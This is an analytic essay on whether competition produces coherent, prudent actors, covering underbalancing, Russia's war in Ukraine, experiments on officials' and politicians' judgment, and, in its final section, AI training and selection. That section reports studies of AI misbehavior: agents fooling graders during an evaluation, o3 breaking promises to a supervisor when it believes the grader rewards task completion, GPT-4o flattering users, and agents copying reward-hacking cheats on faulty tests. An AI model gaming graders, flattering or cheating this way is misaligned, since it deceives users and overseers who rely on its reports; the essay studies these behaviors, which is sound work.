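States can also blunder by doing too little. Randall Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats*, calls this underbalancing. According to a review in E-International Relations, the term means that a state fails to balance, or balances badly, against a dangerous aggressor that cannot be appeased, when the state's efforts are essential to stopping it. Schweller blames domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about the threat or belong to hostile factions, society may be divided, or the government may be too weak to demand sacrifices.

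Another review of the book, E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, describes his cases. In the 1930s, British leaders feared that full rearmament would destabilize the country politically and socially, and voters in a depression wanted the money spent on social programs. Britain therefore strengthened its air defenses but avoided commitments on the continent. French leaders split into three camps over Hitler. One thought he was bluffing, another thought only the threat of war would stop him, and the third was willing to let him have eastern Europe.

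France had also been slow to balance against Germany between 1877 and 1898. Republicans held down military spending partly because they feared that a stronger army would help the Church and the royalists back into power. After 1898 that fear faded, the economy grew, and France armed more effectively. This improvement came from a shift in the balance between French factions rather than from a defeat, since Germany hadn't attacked.

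Schweller's South American case is hard to reconcile with the view that competition rewards coherence. By his account, Paraguay in 1864 was a very cohesive state, while Brazil and Argentina were divided and had failed to arm against it. Paraguay attacked both and was ruined. Its ruler made serious mistakes, such as believing that Argentina was as divided as it had been a few years earlier, but his enemies were also so much larger that they could survive a slow response. Geography made a similar difference in 1940. Britain and France had both underestimated Germany, and France fell in six weeks, while the Channel protected Britain.

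The *Review* objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Everybody now knows that Hitler could not be appeased. Schweller says that Neville Chamberlain's judgment of Hitler was not irrational, then accuses Chamberlain of hubris for thinking he knew Hitler's intentions. A fair count would also include the threats that came to nothing, where governments saved money by doing nothing.

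### Russia's war in Ukraine

The invasion of Ukraine is a current test of whether heavy losses change a great power's policy. Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026) includes missing soldiers in its estimate for the first time. Without unregistered deaths, the figure is still more than 490,000, over thirty times what the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about 1.64 million, but this includes the wounded and comes from Russia's enemy.

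Russia has recently gained little for its losses in Ukraine. The Irish Times' *Russia loses almost half a million lives in war on Ukraine* (2026) describes progress on only "a few small fronts". *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia had its highest monthly losses of the war in October and its highest daily losses in November, just before American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi.

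Russia's economy is strained but working. Annual growth was over 4 percent in 2023–24 and is now forecast at 0.6 percent, and the government pays up to 17 percent interest on its bonds, according to ABC News' *Russia's wartime economy faces long-term erosion from debt and military spending* (2026). Economists cited in the article expect no imminent collapse, partly because the war in Iran has kept oil prices high. The Moscow Times' *Government Submits 3-Year Budget to State Duma* (2026) puts this year's deficit at $88 billion, nearly double earlier projections. More than a third of the new budget goes to the war, according to Euronews' *Новый бюджет РФ* (2026), and Belkin's *Butter melted down into guns* (2026) describes cuts to social spending to help pay for it.

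The harm from the war therefore falls on soldiers, their families, taxpayers and people who depend on social spending, and mostly not on Vladimir Putin. ABC News notes that his approval rating has slipped in recent months but is still higher than before the invasion, and he faces no free election. As Rendall observes, the interests of rulers can differ from those of their states.

Putin may also not regard the war as a blunder, since Russia still holds a large part of Ukraine. It may also be too early to judge, because Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years and left under a leader who had not sent them. But after almost five years, the Kremlin is still fighting despite losses on this scale.

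### Punishment short of death

A defender of Waltz can reply that punishment only has to shift behavior on average, even if it works slowly and the state survives. Psychologist John Nevin's *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences* (1996) provides some evidence for this from wars between 1495 and 1990. States started a larger share of wars after a run of wins and a smaller share after a run of losses, and they waited longer to start another war after losing one. Reward and punishment affect individuals in the same way.

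Defeated states do start fewer wars, but this may not reflect better judgment. They may simply be exhausted or disarmed, as Germany was in the 1920s. Learning from outcomes can also encourage recklessness, since a government whose reckless gamble succeeds by luck will be quicker to gamble again.

A larger problem is that punishment is weakest for the states that matter most to Waltz's theory. The Iraq war killed about one in 65,000 Americans. The war in Ukraine has killed about one in 200 Russians, by Meduza's higher estimate. Estimates of Paraguay's deaths vary enormously, but some exceed half its population. Distance also protected the United States, because no Iraqi army could reach it.

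Nuclear weapons limit how severely other states can punish a great power for its blunders. In 1945 the Allies could invade Germany, remove its government and impose new rules. No coalition would try that against Russia or the United States now, so a nuclear power is very unlikely to suffer the kind of defeat that preceded lasting change in Germany and Japan. The Soviet collapse shows that nuclear weapons can't protect a regime from economic failure or its own citizens. But that kind of collapse comes decades after the policies that contributed to it and has many causes, so it is a poor guide to which foreign policies were mistakes.

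Governments that face little threat may become careless. In Mearsheimer's summary, Barry Posen argues that states behave strategically when they face serious threats, but that in safer times their armed forces' bad organizational habits take over. Lebow finds that great powers were among the last to learn that war no longer brings status.

Protection from ruin can also make it more reasonable for a state to take risks. Suppose a war offers a 40 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 60 percent chance of losing 5, for an average gain of 1. A great power can absorb the loss and try again, but a small state should stay at peace if losing 5 would ruin it. Strong states might therefore start more wars, and lose many of them, even if their judgment is no worse than that of weak states. This calculation omits the harm to the country attacked. Most of the people who died in the Iraq War were Iraqis,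 and their deaths did not weaken the United States.

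## Experiments on the judgment of officials and politicians

A government's fortunes are a poor measure of its officials' judgment, so researchers have also tested that judgment directly by giving officials and politicians problems to solve, often the same ones they gave to ordinary citizens. If competition among states produced sound judgment, officials and politicians should do noticeably better than ordinary citizens.

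### How well officials judge uncertainty

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they were studying at four military colleges. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Every official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 estimates.

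A reasonable estimate can still turn out wrong, so testing someone's judgment takes many estimates. When a well-calibrated person gives 100 statements a 90 percent chance of being true, about 90 of them are true. When these officials gave statements a 90 percent chance, only 57 percent were true, and when they gave statements a 10 percent chance, 32 percent were true. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

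Friedman scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Officials generally gave true statements higher chances than false ones, but their excess certainty canceled out the benefit of this knowledge. For example, the statements they rated at 90 percent had an average score of about 0.35. If they had said 57 percent instead, the score would have been about 0.245.

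A survey full of surprising facts can make anybody look overconfident, so comparing the officials with other people is more informative than looking at their scores alone. Friedman gave one of the surveys to 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. When those people said 80 percent, they were right 55 percent of the time, the same as the officials. When they said 95 percent, they were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the officials. A career in national security seems to have improved calibration only slightly, if at all.

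If danger sharpens judgment, officials from threatened countries should also do better than officials from safe ones. Friedman couldn't test this because he didn't ask for nationalities, to keep the answers anonymous. He did ask whether respondents were US citizens, and the Americans were more overconfident than the rest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The United States is unusually safe, so the difference is in the direction a realist would expect, but it is small and could have many other causes.

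Friedman also tried to reduce the bias. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, while 643 others did not. The reading took two minutes on average. Those who read it scored 0.274 and the others scored 0.291. The difference arose almost entirely because the readers gave less extreme answers. The readers still did worse than someone who always said 50 percent, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted beyond the survey.

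It is still surprising that governments hadn't already tried something so simple. Every group of officials told Friedman that this kind of feedback was new to them. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted keeping systematic records of their accuracy, arguing that the records would expose analysts to too much criticism. These agencies have strong incentives to judge well, but, like the Indian mill owners who had never recorded defects, they have mostly not adopted a practice that would help.

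Another of Friedman's experiments tested whether officials' probability estimates were coherent. He asked some officials for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them. People apparently find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. A government that asked one agency whether a rival would attack, and another whether the rival would hold back, could therefore hear that both were likely.

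### Elected politicians and errors of choice

Elected politicians often make the decisions that officials advise on. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested incumbent politicians and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel on the same set of tasks, which commonly lead people to make inconsistent choices.

In one task, 154 politicians completed a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Other participants read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so the certain option is that 400 people die. When the description emphasized lives saved, 41 percent of politicians and 36 percent of citizens chose the gamble.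 When it emphasized deaths, 80 percent of politicians and 71 percent of citizens did. Each politician saw only one version, but the gap implies that at least 39 percent of them would have chosen differently given the other.

Calling a policy the status quo had a similar effect. Politicians chose between an economic plan with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent deficit and one with 5 percent growth and a 5 percent deficit. The first plan got 69 percent support when it was described as the existing policy and 34 percent when it was described as the alternative. Among citizens, the figures were 68 and 40 percent.

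The largest difference between politicians and citizens came in a task about sunk costs, which is money already spent that shouldn't affect the next decision. In the scenario, a government had put $500 million into a loan program and got back less than it expected, and the department running the program wanted another $100 million. Eighty-four percent of politicians voted to extend the program, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians have a stronger tendency to keep funding a disappointing program because of the money already spent on it.

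The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reproduce the task's wording, which makes that conclusion doubtful. The department projected that the extension would recover both the new $100 million and the original shortfall, which was $50 million in one version and $200 million in the other. Anyone who believed the projection expected $150 million or $300 million back from spending $100 million, and so had a good reason to vote yes. If the money already lost had swayed politicians, more of them should have voted to extend after the larger loss, but 81 percent did so after the larger loss and 86 percent after the smaller one. Perhaps politicians trust departments' projections more than citizens do, which might be a different kind of mistake.

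The experiments therefore support the claim that politicians are as prone to these errors as citizens better than the claim that they are more prone. Even so, the result is a difficulty for the view that competition improves judgment. Two of the researchers wrote in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018) that they found it surprising because politicians have expert advisers, regularly evaluate programs and should, at least in theory, be held accountable for poor decisions. Some versions of the loan task reminded politicians of this accountability by adding that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Support for the extension was 81 percent with the reminder and 86 percent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

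### Whether elites differ from the public

Joshua Kertzer looked for such differences across the field in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*. He gathered 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on the public, which gave him 162 comparisons of whether a change in wording or information affected one group more than the other. After he corrected for the number of tests, only 19 comparisons, or 12 percent, showed a significant difference.

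Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's calculation but questioned what it implies, because most of the changes tested had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites, and two groups that both ignore a change will look alike whatever their judgment. Elites responded differently in 43 percent of the cases where the public responded, and the public responded differently in 63 percent of the cases where elites did.

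These higher figures probably overstate the gap, because effects that reach significance in small samples tend to be inflated by chance. They also measure only the size of a difference, not whether elites chose better or worse. Kertzer's review is therefore fair evidence against a large general advantage for elites, but it doesn't rule out advantages on particular problems.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of American elites and the public between 1975 and 2018, and found them much more alike once he accounted for characteristics such as education and age. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) took this as a reason to value expertise less. That goes somewhat too far, because two people can want the same policy while only one knows how to carry it out.

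Elites can also misjudge their own country's public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 other Americans. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They could have corrected this error by reading opinion polls, which are far easier to interpret than a rival's intentions.

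### Deciding in groups

States mostly decide through cabinets, councils and committees, where one person might catch another's mistake. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) used three large experiments to test whether groups correct three biases that can make a government more willing to fight: thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation), assuming that an adversary did harm on purpose, and a greater readiness to gamble when facing losses, as in the disease problem.

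Some participants decided alone, some in groups where a leader had the final say, and some in groups whose members decided as equals. Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases, and groups with more varied members did no better than groups of similar people.

Voting cancels errors that people make in different directions, but it can magnify an error that most of them share. If five politicians like those in the disease experiment voted without talking to one another, each would have a 41 percent chance of choosing the gamble when the description emphasized lives saved, and a majority would choose it about 33 percent of the time. When the description emphasized deaths, each would have an 80 percent chance, and a majority would choose it about 94 percent of the time. The wording would therefore change the group's chance of choosing the gamble by 61 percentage points, compared with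 39 for a single politician.

The experiments support Yarhi-Milo's objection to Mearsheimer and Rosato that free deliberation does not correct a bias the participants share. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the findings to the war in Ukraine. He thought Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that group discussion would probably not restrain him.

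However, the participants were not officials, and they had met for a single task. A cabinet has staff, intelligence reports and members who have spent years watching one another make mistakes. Its members also have careers to protect, which can make them less willing than strangers to disagree.

### From one person's error to a state's decision

Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into quick survey answers than into real decisions, and he treats the answers as a measure of intuition. A crisis would make most officials think harder, but it would also leave them short of time and sleep, so they would not necessarily be less biased than in a classroom.

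Results from real intelligence work are more mixed than those from the surveys. By Friedman's account, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that its analysts were too cautious. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of American intelligence agencies. The early ones were quite overconfident, but they improved over time. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

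The Canadian result suggests that review by colleagues and supervisors can remove individual overconfidence, and may even overcorrect it. It could also mean that intelligence analysts are more careful than army officers. Comparing the same analysts' survey answers with their official forecasts would help distinguish these explanations. If institutions correct their members' errors, competition may have favored good institutions without improving anyone's personal judgment, much as war in China and Europe favored organization. However, leaders can still ignore careful forecasts or choose not to request them.

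An official's error also changes a decision only when it moves the estimate across the threshold for acting. Suppose a government will approve a rescue mission if the chance of success is above 50 percent. An adviser who says 90 percent when the true chance is 57 percent leads it to the same choice as a well-calibrated adviser. But if failure could start a war and the government insists on 80 percent, the overconfident adviser leads it into a mistake. Overconfidence of the kind Friedman measured should therefore do the most harm in decisions where failure would be most damaging to the state.

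Some biases may even help. In the evolutionary model of overconfidence, inflated beliefs are useful when the prize is large relative to the losses from fighting. In *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics* (2005), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued more broadly that good judgment depends on emotion. He objected that his colleagues used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if rational people had no emotions. He drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's research on patients whose brain injuries had dulled their feelings but left their intelligence intact. These patients could reason well about problems in the laboratory, yet made ruinous decisions about their own money and work.

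The patients show that people need some emotion when making decisions, but not that any particular emotion improves those decisions. Horror of another world war seems to have made Neville Chamberlain's policy worse, but a similar dread may have helped John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. A test that classified both men as biased by emotion would be accurate, but it wouldn't predict which of them was about to make a mistake.

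## Whether competition among AI systems would make them coherent

Some researchers expect competition to do for artificial intelligence what Waltz expected it to do for states. They argue that an AI system with conflicting aims wastes resources or lets others exploit it. Its makers fix it or its customers leave, so the systems that remain in use pursue consistent goals. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, runs a warehouse. Each morning it orders stock because it prefers full shelves, and each afternoon it sends the stock back because it prefers low inventory. If every round trip costs $300, the owner loses about $110,000 a year and will soon look for another agent.

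This matters for safety because a coherent system may not behave well. A system that consistently pursued a goal its makers hadn't intended could be harder to correct than one whose actions kept undermining each other.

### How the argument developed

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to modify themselves would try to become rational. A system that noticed it was paying for trades that returned it to where it started, like the academic trading contracts with the dean, would have reason to change its preferences. Omohundro thought evolution removes only the irrational behavior that regularly harms a creature in its environment, so he did not rely on selection alone. His example was an Australian beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which did not exist when the species evolved. A self-improving system could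 look for such weaknesses before anyone exploited them. This argument assumes that the system already reasons well about itself, and it is closer to Mearsheimer and Rosato's view that leaders foresee punishment than to Waltz's view.

In 2021, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued more cautiously, in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior*, that incoherence gives a system, or the people who build it, a reason to make it more coherent. A year later she stressed that nobody knows how strong this force is or how far it would push a system.

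Competition also doesn't determine which coherent preferences a system ends up with. If a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing any one of those preferences ends the cycle and stops the losses equally well. Its favorite then becomes A, B or C, depending on which preference it reverses.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems vary, that later systems inherit traits from earlier ones, and that some traits help systems spread. He expected rivalry among companies and among militaries to push people into letting AI make more decisions with less supervision. He predicted that selection would favor selfish systems, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at others' expense. Selfishness in this sense is close to Rendall's idea of fitness as influence,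 but it doesn't require coherence. A chatbot with conflicting aims could still spread because people enjoy its company.

### What the theorems leave open

According to coherence theorems, an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some quantity, called utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that this rules out very little behavior. A robot that only twitches maximizes utility if its utility is highest when it makes exactly those twitches. The warehouse agent is also coherent if it values ordering and returning stock for their own sake, and it looks incoherent only because we assume it cares about money or shelves.

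Grace's article, partly a reply to Shah, argued that real systems have preferences about ordinary things like money, and that a system with such preferences loses by being incoherent. This seems right about the warehouse, but the owner would replace the agent even if it wanted to return stock. Customers punish behavior that harms them, whatever preferences lie behind it, and have no reason to punish an inconsistency that doesn't harm them.

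The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), arguing that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing options that are worse by its own standards. The theorems cited for this claim assume, among other things, that the agent can rank every pair of options, which it may not need to do.

For example, an agent that spends a charity's money might have no preference between restoring a forest and restoring a lake. It still has no preference when $100 is added to the forest budget, so the two options aren't exactly tied. Someone could try to exploit this by getting the agent to swap the forest with the extra $100 for the lake, and then the lake for the forest without the extra $100. But the agent would refuse the second swap, and so avoid the loss, if it never chose anything it considers worse than an option it has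 already turned down.

An agent like this wastes nothing, even though no single scale of value describes its choices. Thornley has suggested building such gaps in preferences into AI systems so that they won't resist being shut down. But the rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down, and an agent that starts every conversation afresh might not.

### Training rewards what the grader scores

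The fastest selection happens while developers are training a model. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The competition is among possible answers, and the losing ones become rarer.

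Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this process follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, the equation is:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with w

Here w is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and covariance measures how much two things vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers are right more often. If one step multiplies the probability of each long answer by 1.1 and of each short answer by 0.9, long answers rise from 50 to 55 percent of the total, even though the grader scored only correctness.

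Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by a suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the version, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. Because the equation is true by definition, this close match mainly shows that researchers can measure such traits accurately. The equation doesn't predict which traits will accompany high scores.

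Coherence could spread in this way if coherent answers scored better, but a useless habit could spread too. Soubki and colleagues compare hitchhiking traits to the long tail of the widowbird. Similarly, Chile adopted the spiked helmet along with Prussian training methods.

Developers can sometimes predict these changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation that predicts them from how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how strongly the grader favors it. Beam's developers fitted the equation's constant to one training run, compared the equation's predictions with results from 318 runs, and used the equation to suppress unwanted habits such as needless formatting.

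The equation describes the same kind of growth as the earlier calculation for states. A type of answer that starts as one in 100 answers and has an advantage of 0.05 per training step reaches a 9-to-1 majority in about 136 steps, while sensible states that started equally rare needed about 3,400 years to reach the same majority.

Training meets the four conditions for selection better than international politics does. A model gives varied answers, the differences affect their scores, the adjusted model retains what scored well, and the grader can stay the same throughout. But competition can still pick only the best of what somebody has tried, as Alchian warned. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if none of the available answers displayed it, however useful it might have been.

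The weakness lies in what the grader measures. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this to a problem in firms, where strong rewards for work that managers can measure draw effort away from work they can't. The paper describes an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, in which about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding or fooling the grading system rather than the assigned tasks. Some agents refused or held back, and the paper cautions that the episode doesn't show how the agents acquired their behavior.

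### Whether training favors a single goal

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might produce one goal that applies everywhere, because a widely useful way of thinking gets reinforced in more situations. But that goal could be doing well in training itself. A system with some other long-term aim would have to reason each time that scoring well serves that aim. If training never uses this extra step, the step may gradually disappear.

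A hypothetical example shows why variety in training tasks matters. One habit scores well only on chess problems. A second habit, working out what the grader checks and supplying it, scores well on every task but starts out 100 times rarer. Each training step in which a habit scores well multiplies its weight by 1.05. If all 200 steps use chess problems, both habits grow by the same factor and the general one stays 100 times rarer. If only 20 steps use chess problems, the general habit ends up about 65 times as common as the chess habit.

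*Physics of RL* analyzes a simplified mathematical model and similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

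However, "do what the developers intend" is also a general habit. It scores as well as pleasing the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so variety alone favors neither habit. Pleasing the grader scores higher only where the grader makes mistakes.

To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

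The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In 14 other coding tests on matters of style, such as the type of quotation marks, o3 also tended to side more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied. There was little or no such trend when beliefs about what users or developers wanted were set against each other. Højmark and colleagues also found that training a different OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

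The late version of o3 is more coherent than the early one in the sense that a single rule explains more of its behavior. But changing one belief moved its rate of promise-breaking by 78 points. A government with this disposition would keep or break its treaties depending on what its patron rewarded that year. Other governments would have little reason to rely on its word, because its conduct would vary even while its aim stayed the same.

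The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and the original model were trained differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Whether more capable models are more consistent

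If improving a model also made it coherent, its remaining mistakes should look increasingly like the pursuit of one wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They divided each model's error into bias (its tendency to make the same mistake every time) and variance (the scatter among its answers). They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

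They tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions but tended to err less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Combining several answers made the errors more consistent, much as voting cancels people's scattered mistakes.

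Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model is less erratic. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 percent, although the large model's answers have half the variance. The findings are better evidence about which kind of failure remains than about the amount of incoherence.

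Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. These rankings only record impressions, and people may simply notice more contradictions in something that does more things. The result does fit Allison's picture of a government as a collection of organizations, each with its own routines.

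Studies of stated preferences point the other way. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models had fewer cyclic preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sets tested were cyclic. Both results can be true, since a model may rank outcomes consistently and still fail in inconsistent ways when it tries to bring one about. But neither study separates the effects of competition from those of everything else that makes large models different from small ones.

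### What developers and customers choose

Developers decide which trained models to release, and customers decide which ones to use. Models differ in lasting ways, popular ones bring in money for training their successors, and a successor usually inherits much of its predecessor's data and method. New versions appear every few months, so this selection is slower than training but far faster than selection among states. But customers' needs also change quickly, partly because the models change what people try to do.

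There are fewer competitors among AI systems than there appear to be. A million copies of one model share the same flaws, so they are more like one competitor than a million, and only a few companies make the leading models. Waltz's concession that selection works less well in an oligopoly applies here too.

Brennan and colleagues show that when copies share the same risks, selection may not favor a single best action. In their example, only copies that complete the task reproduce in 80 percent of generations, and only copies that obey a rule of conduct reproduce in the other 20 percent. An individual copy does best by always completing the task, which gives it an 80 percent chance of reproducing. But if every copy does this, the line dies out in the first generation that requires obeying the rule, and its chance of lasting ten generations is about 11 percent.

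The line grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies complete the task and 20 percent obey the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time. Brennan and colleagues relate this to Kelly's rule for gamblers. An observer who compared two copies facing the same choice might think they had conflicting aims, even though selection favors the mixture. The result depends on the assumption that a wrong choice leaves no offspring, a harsher outcome than in most markets.

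In practice, customers reward whatever they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flatter its users. Small-scale trials had suggested that users liked the new version, though some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt it was slightly off. Selection by users favored flattery in this case, and OpenAI used its own judgment to withdraw the update within days, after public criticism. The company later said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

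Developers can do this because, like breeders, they choose which traits to keep. They can inspect a model, find a trait they dislike and train against it before the next release. The closest equivalent among states is the Allied occupation of Germany and Japan, which required total victory.

Customers have reason to want some coherence. Someone who uses an agent to book a trip wants it to finish without canceling its own reservations, but also to stop when told and to take up an unrelated goal the next day. A successful agent may therefore pursue thousands of people's aims for an hour each, acting consistently within each job, without keeping any aim of its own. A state is different because its interest in survival carries over from one crisis to the next.

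### What wins in tournaments

In a 2025 study, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros made language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete directly in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Players that scored well had more copies in the next phase.

The models generally survived, and each company's models had a distinct and lasting style. Google's exploited cooperative opponents, Anthropic's were quick to forgive, and OpenAI's kept cooperating, which proved disastrous when hostile players were common. Selection requires such lasting differences, but which style worked best depended on the other players. Mearsheimer raised the same difficulty about prudent states among reckless ones.

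An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) combined elimination with emulation. Agents decided how much to give one another, and every gift was worth more to the recipient than to the giver. The richer half of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies. Groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. The same rewards and punishments thus led to different conduct, which illustrates on a small scale Kahler's doubt that structures have consistent effects.

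In a 2026 study that draws on theories of nuclear strategy, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline, which suggests that a model's apparent caution can depend heavily on the expected length of the game. The study did not replace losing players with copies of the winner, so it examines which conduct wins a crisis but not whether that conduct spreads afterward.

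### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and can read one another's work, so behavior can spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

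In the first experiment, 7 percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

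Approval explains part of this. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labeled it accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. But the record also supplied a method that worked. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing cheats that were nearly all labeled rejected.

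Vaid's agents responded to both acceptance and success, like the states in Waltz's theory. Vaid's own comparison is with people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so. Copying made the agents more like their teammates but less consistent individually, since the same model under the same rule behaved one way alone and almost the opposite way with teammates.

Copying easily meets the speed condition. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

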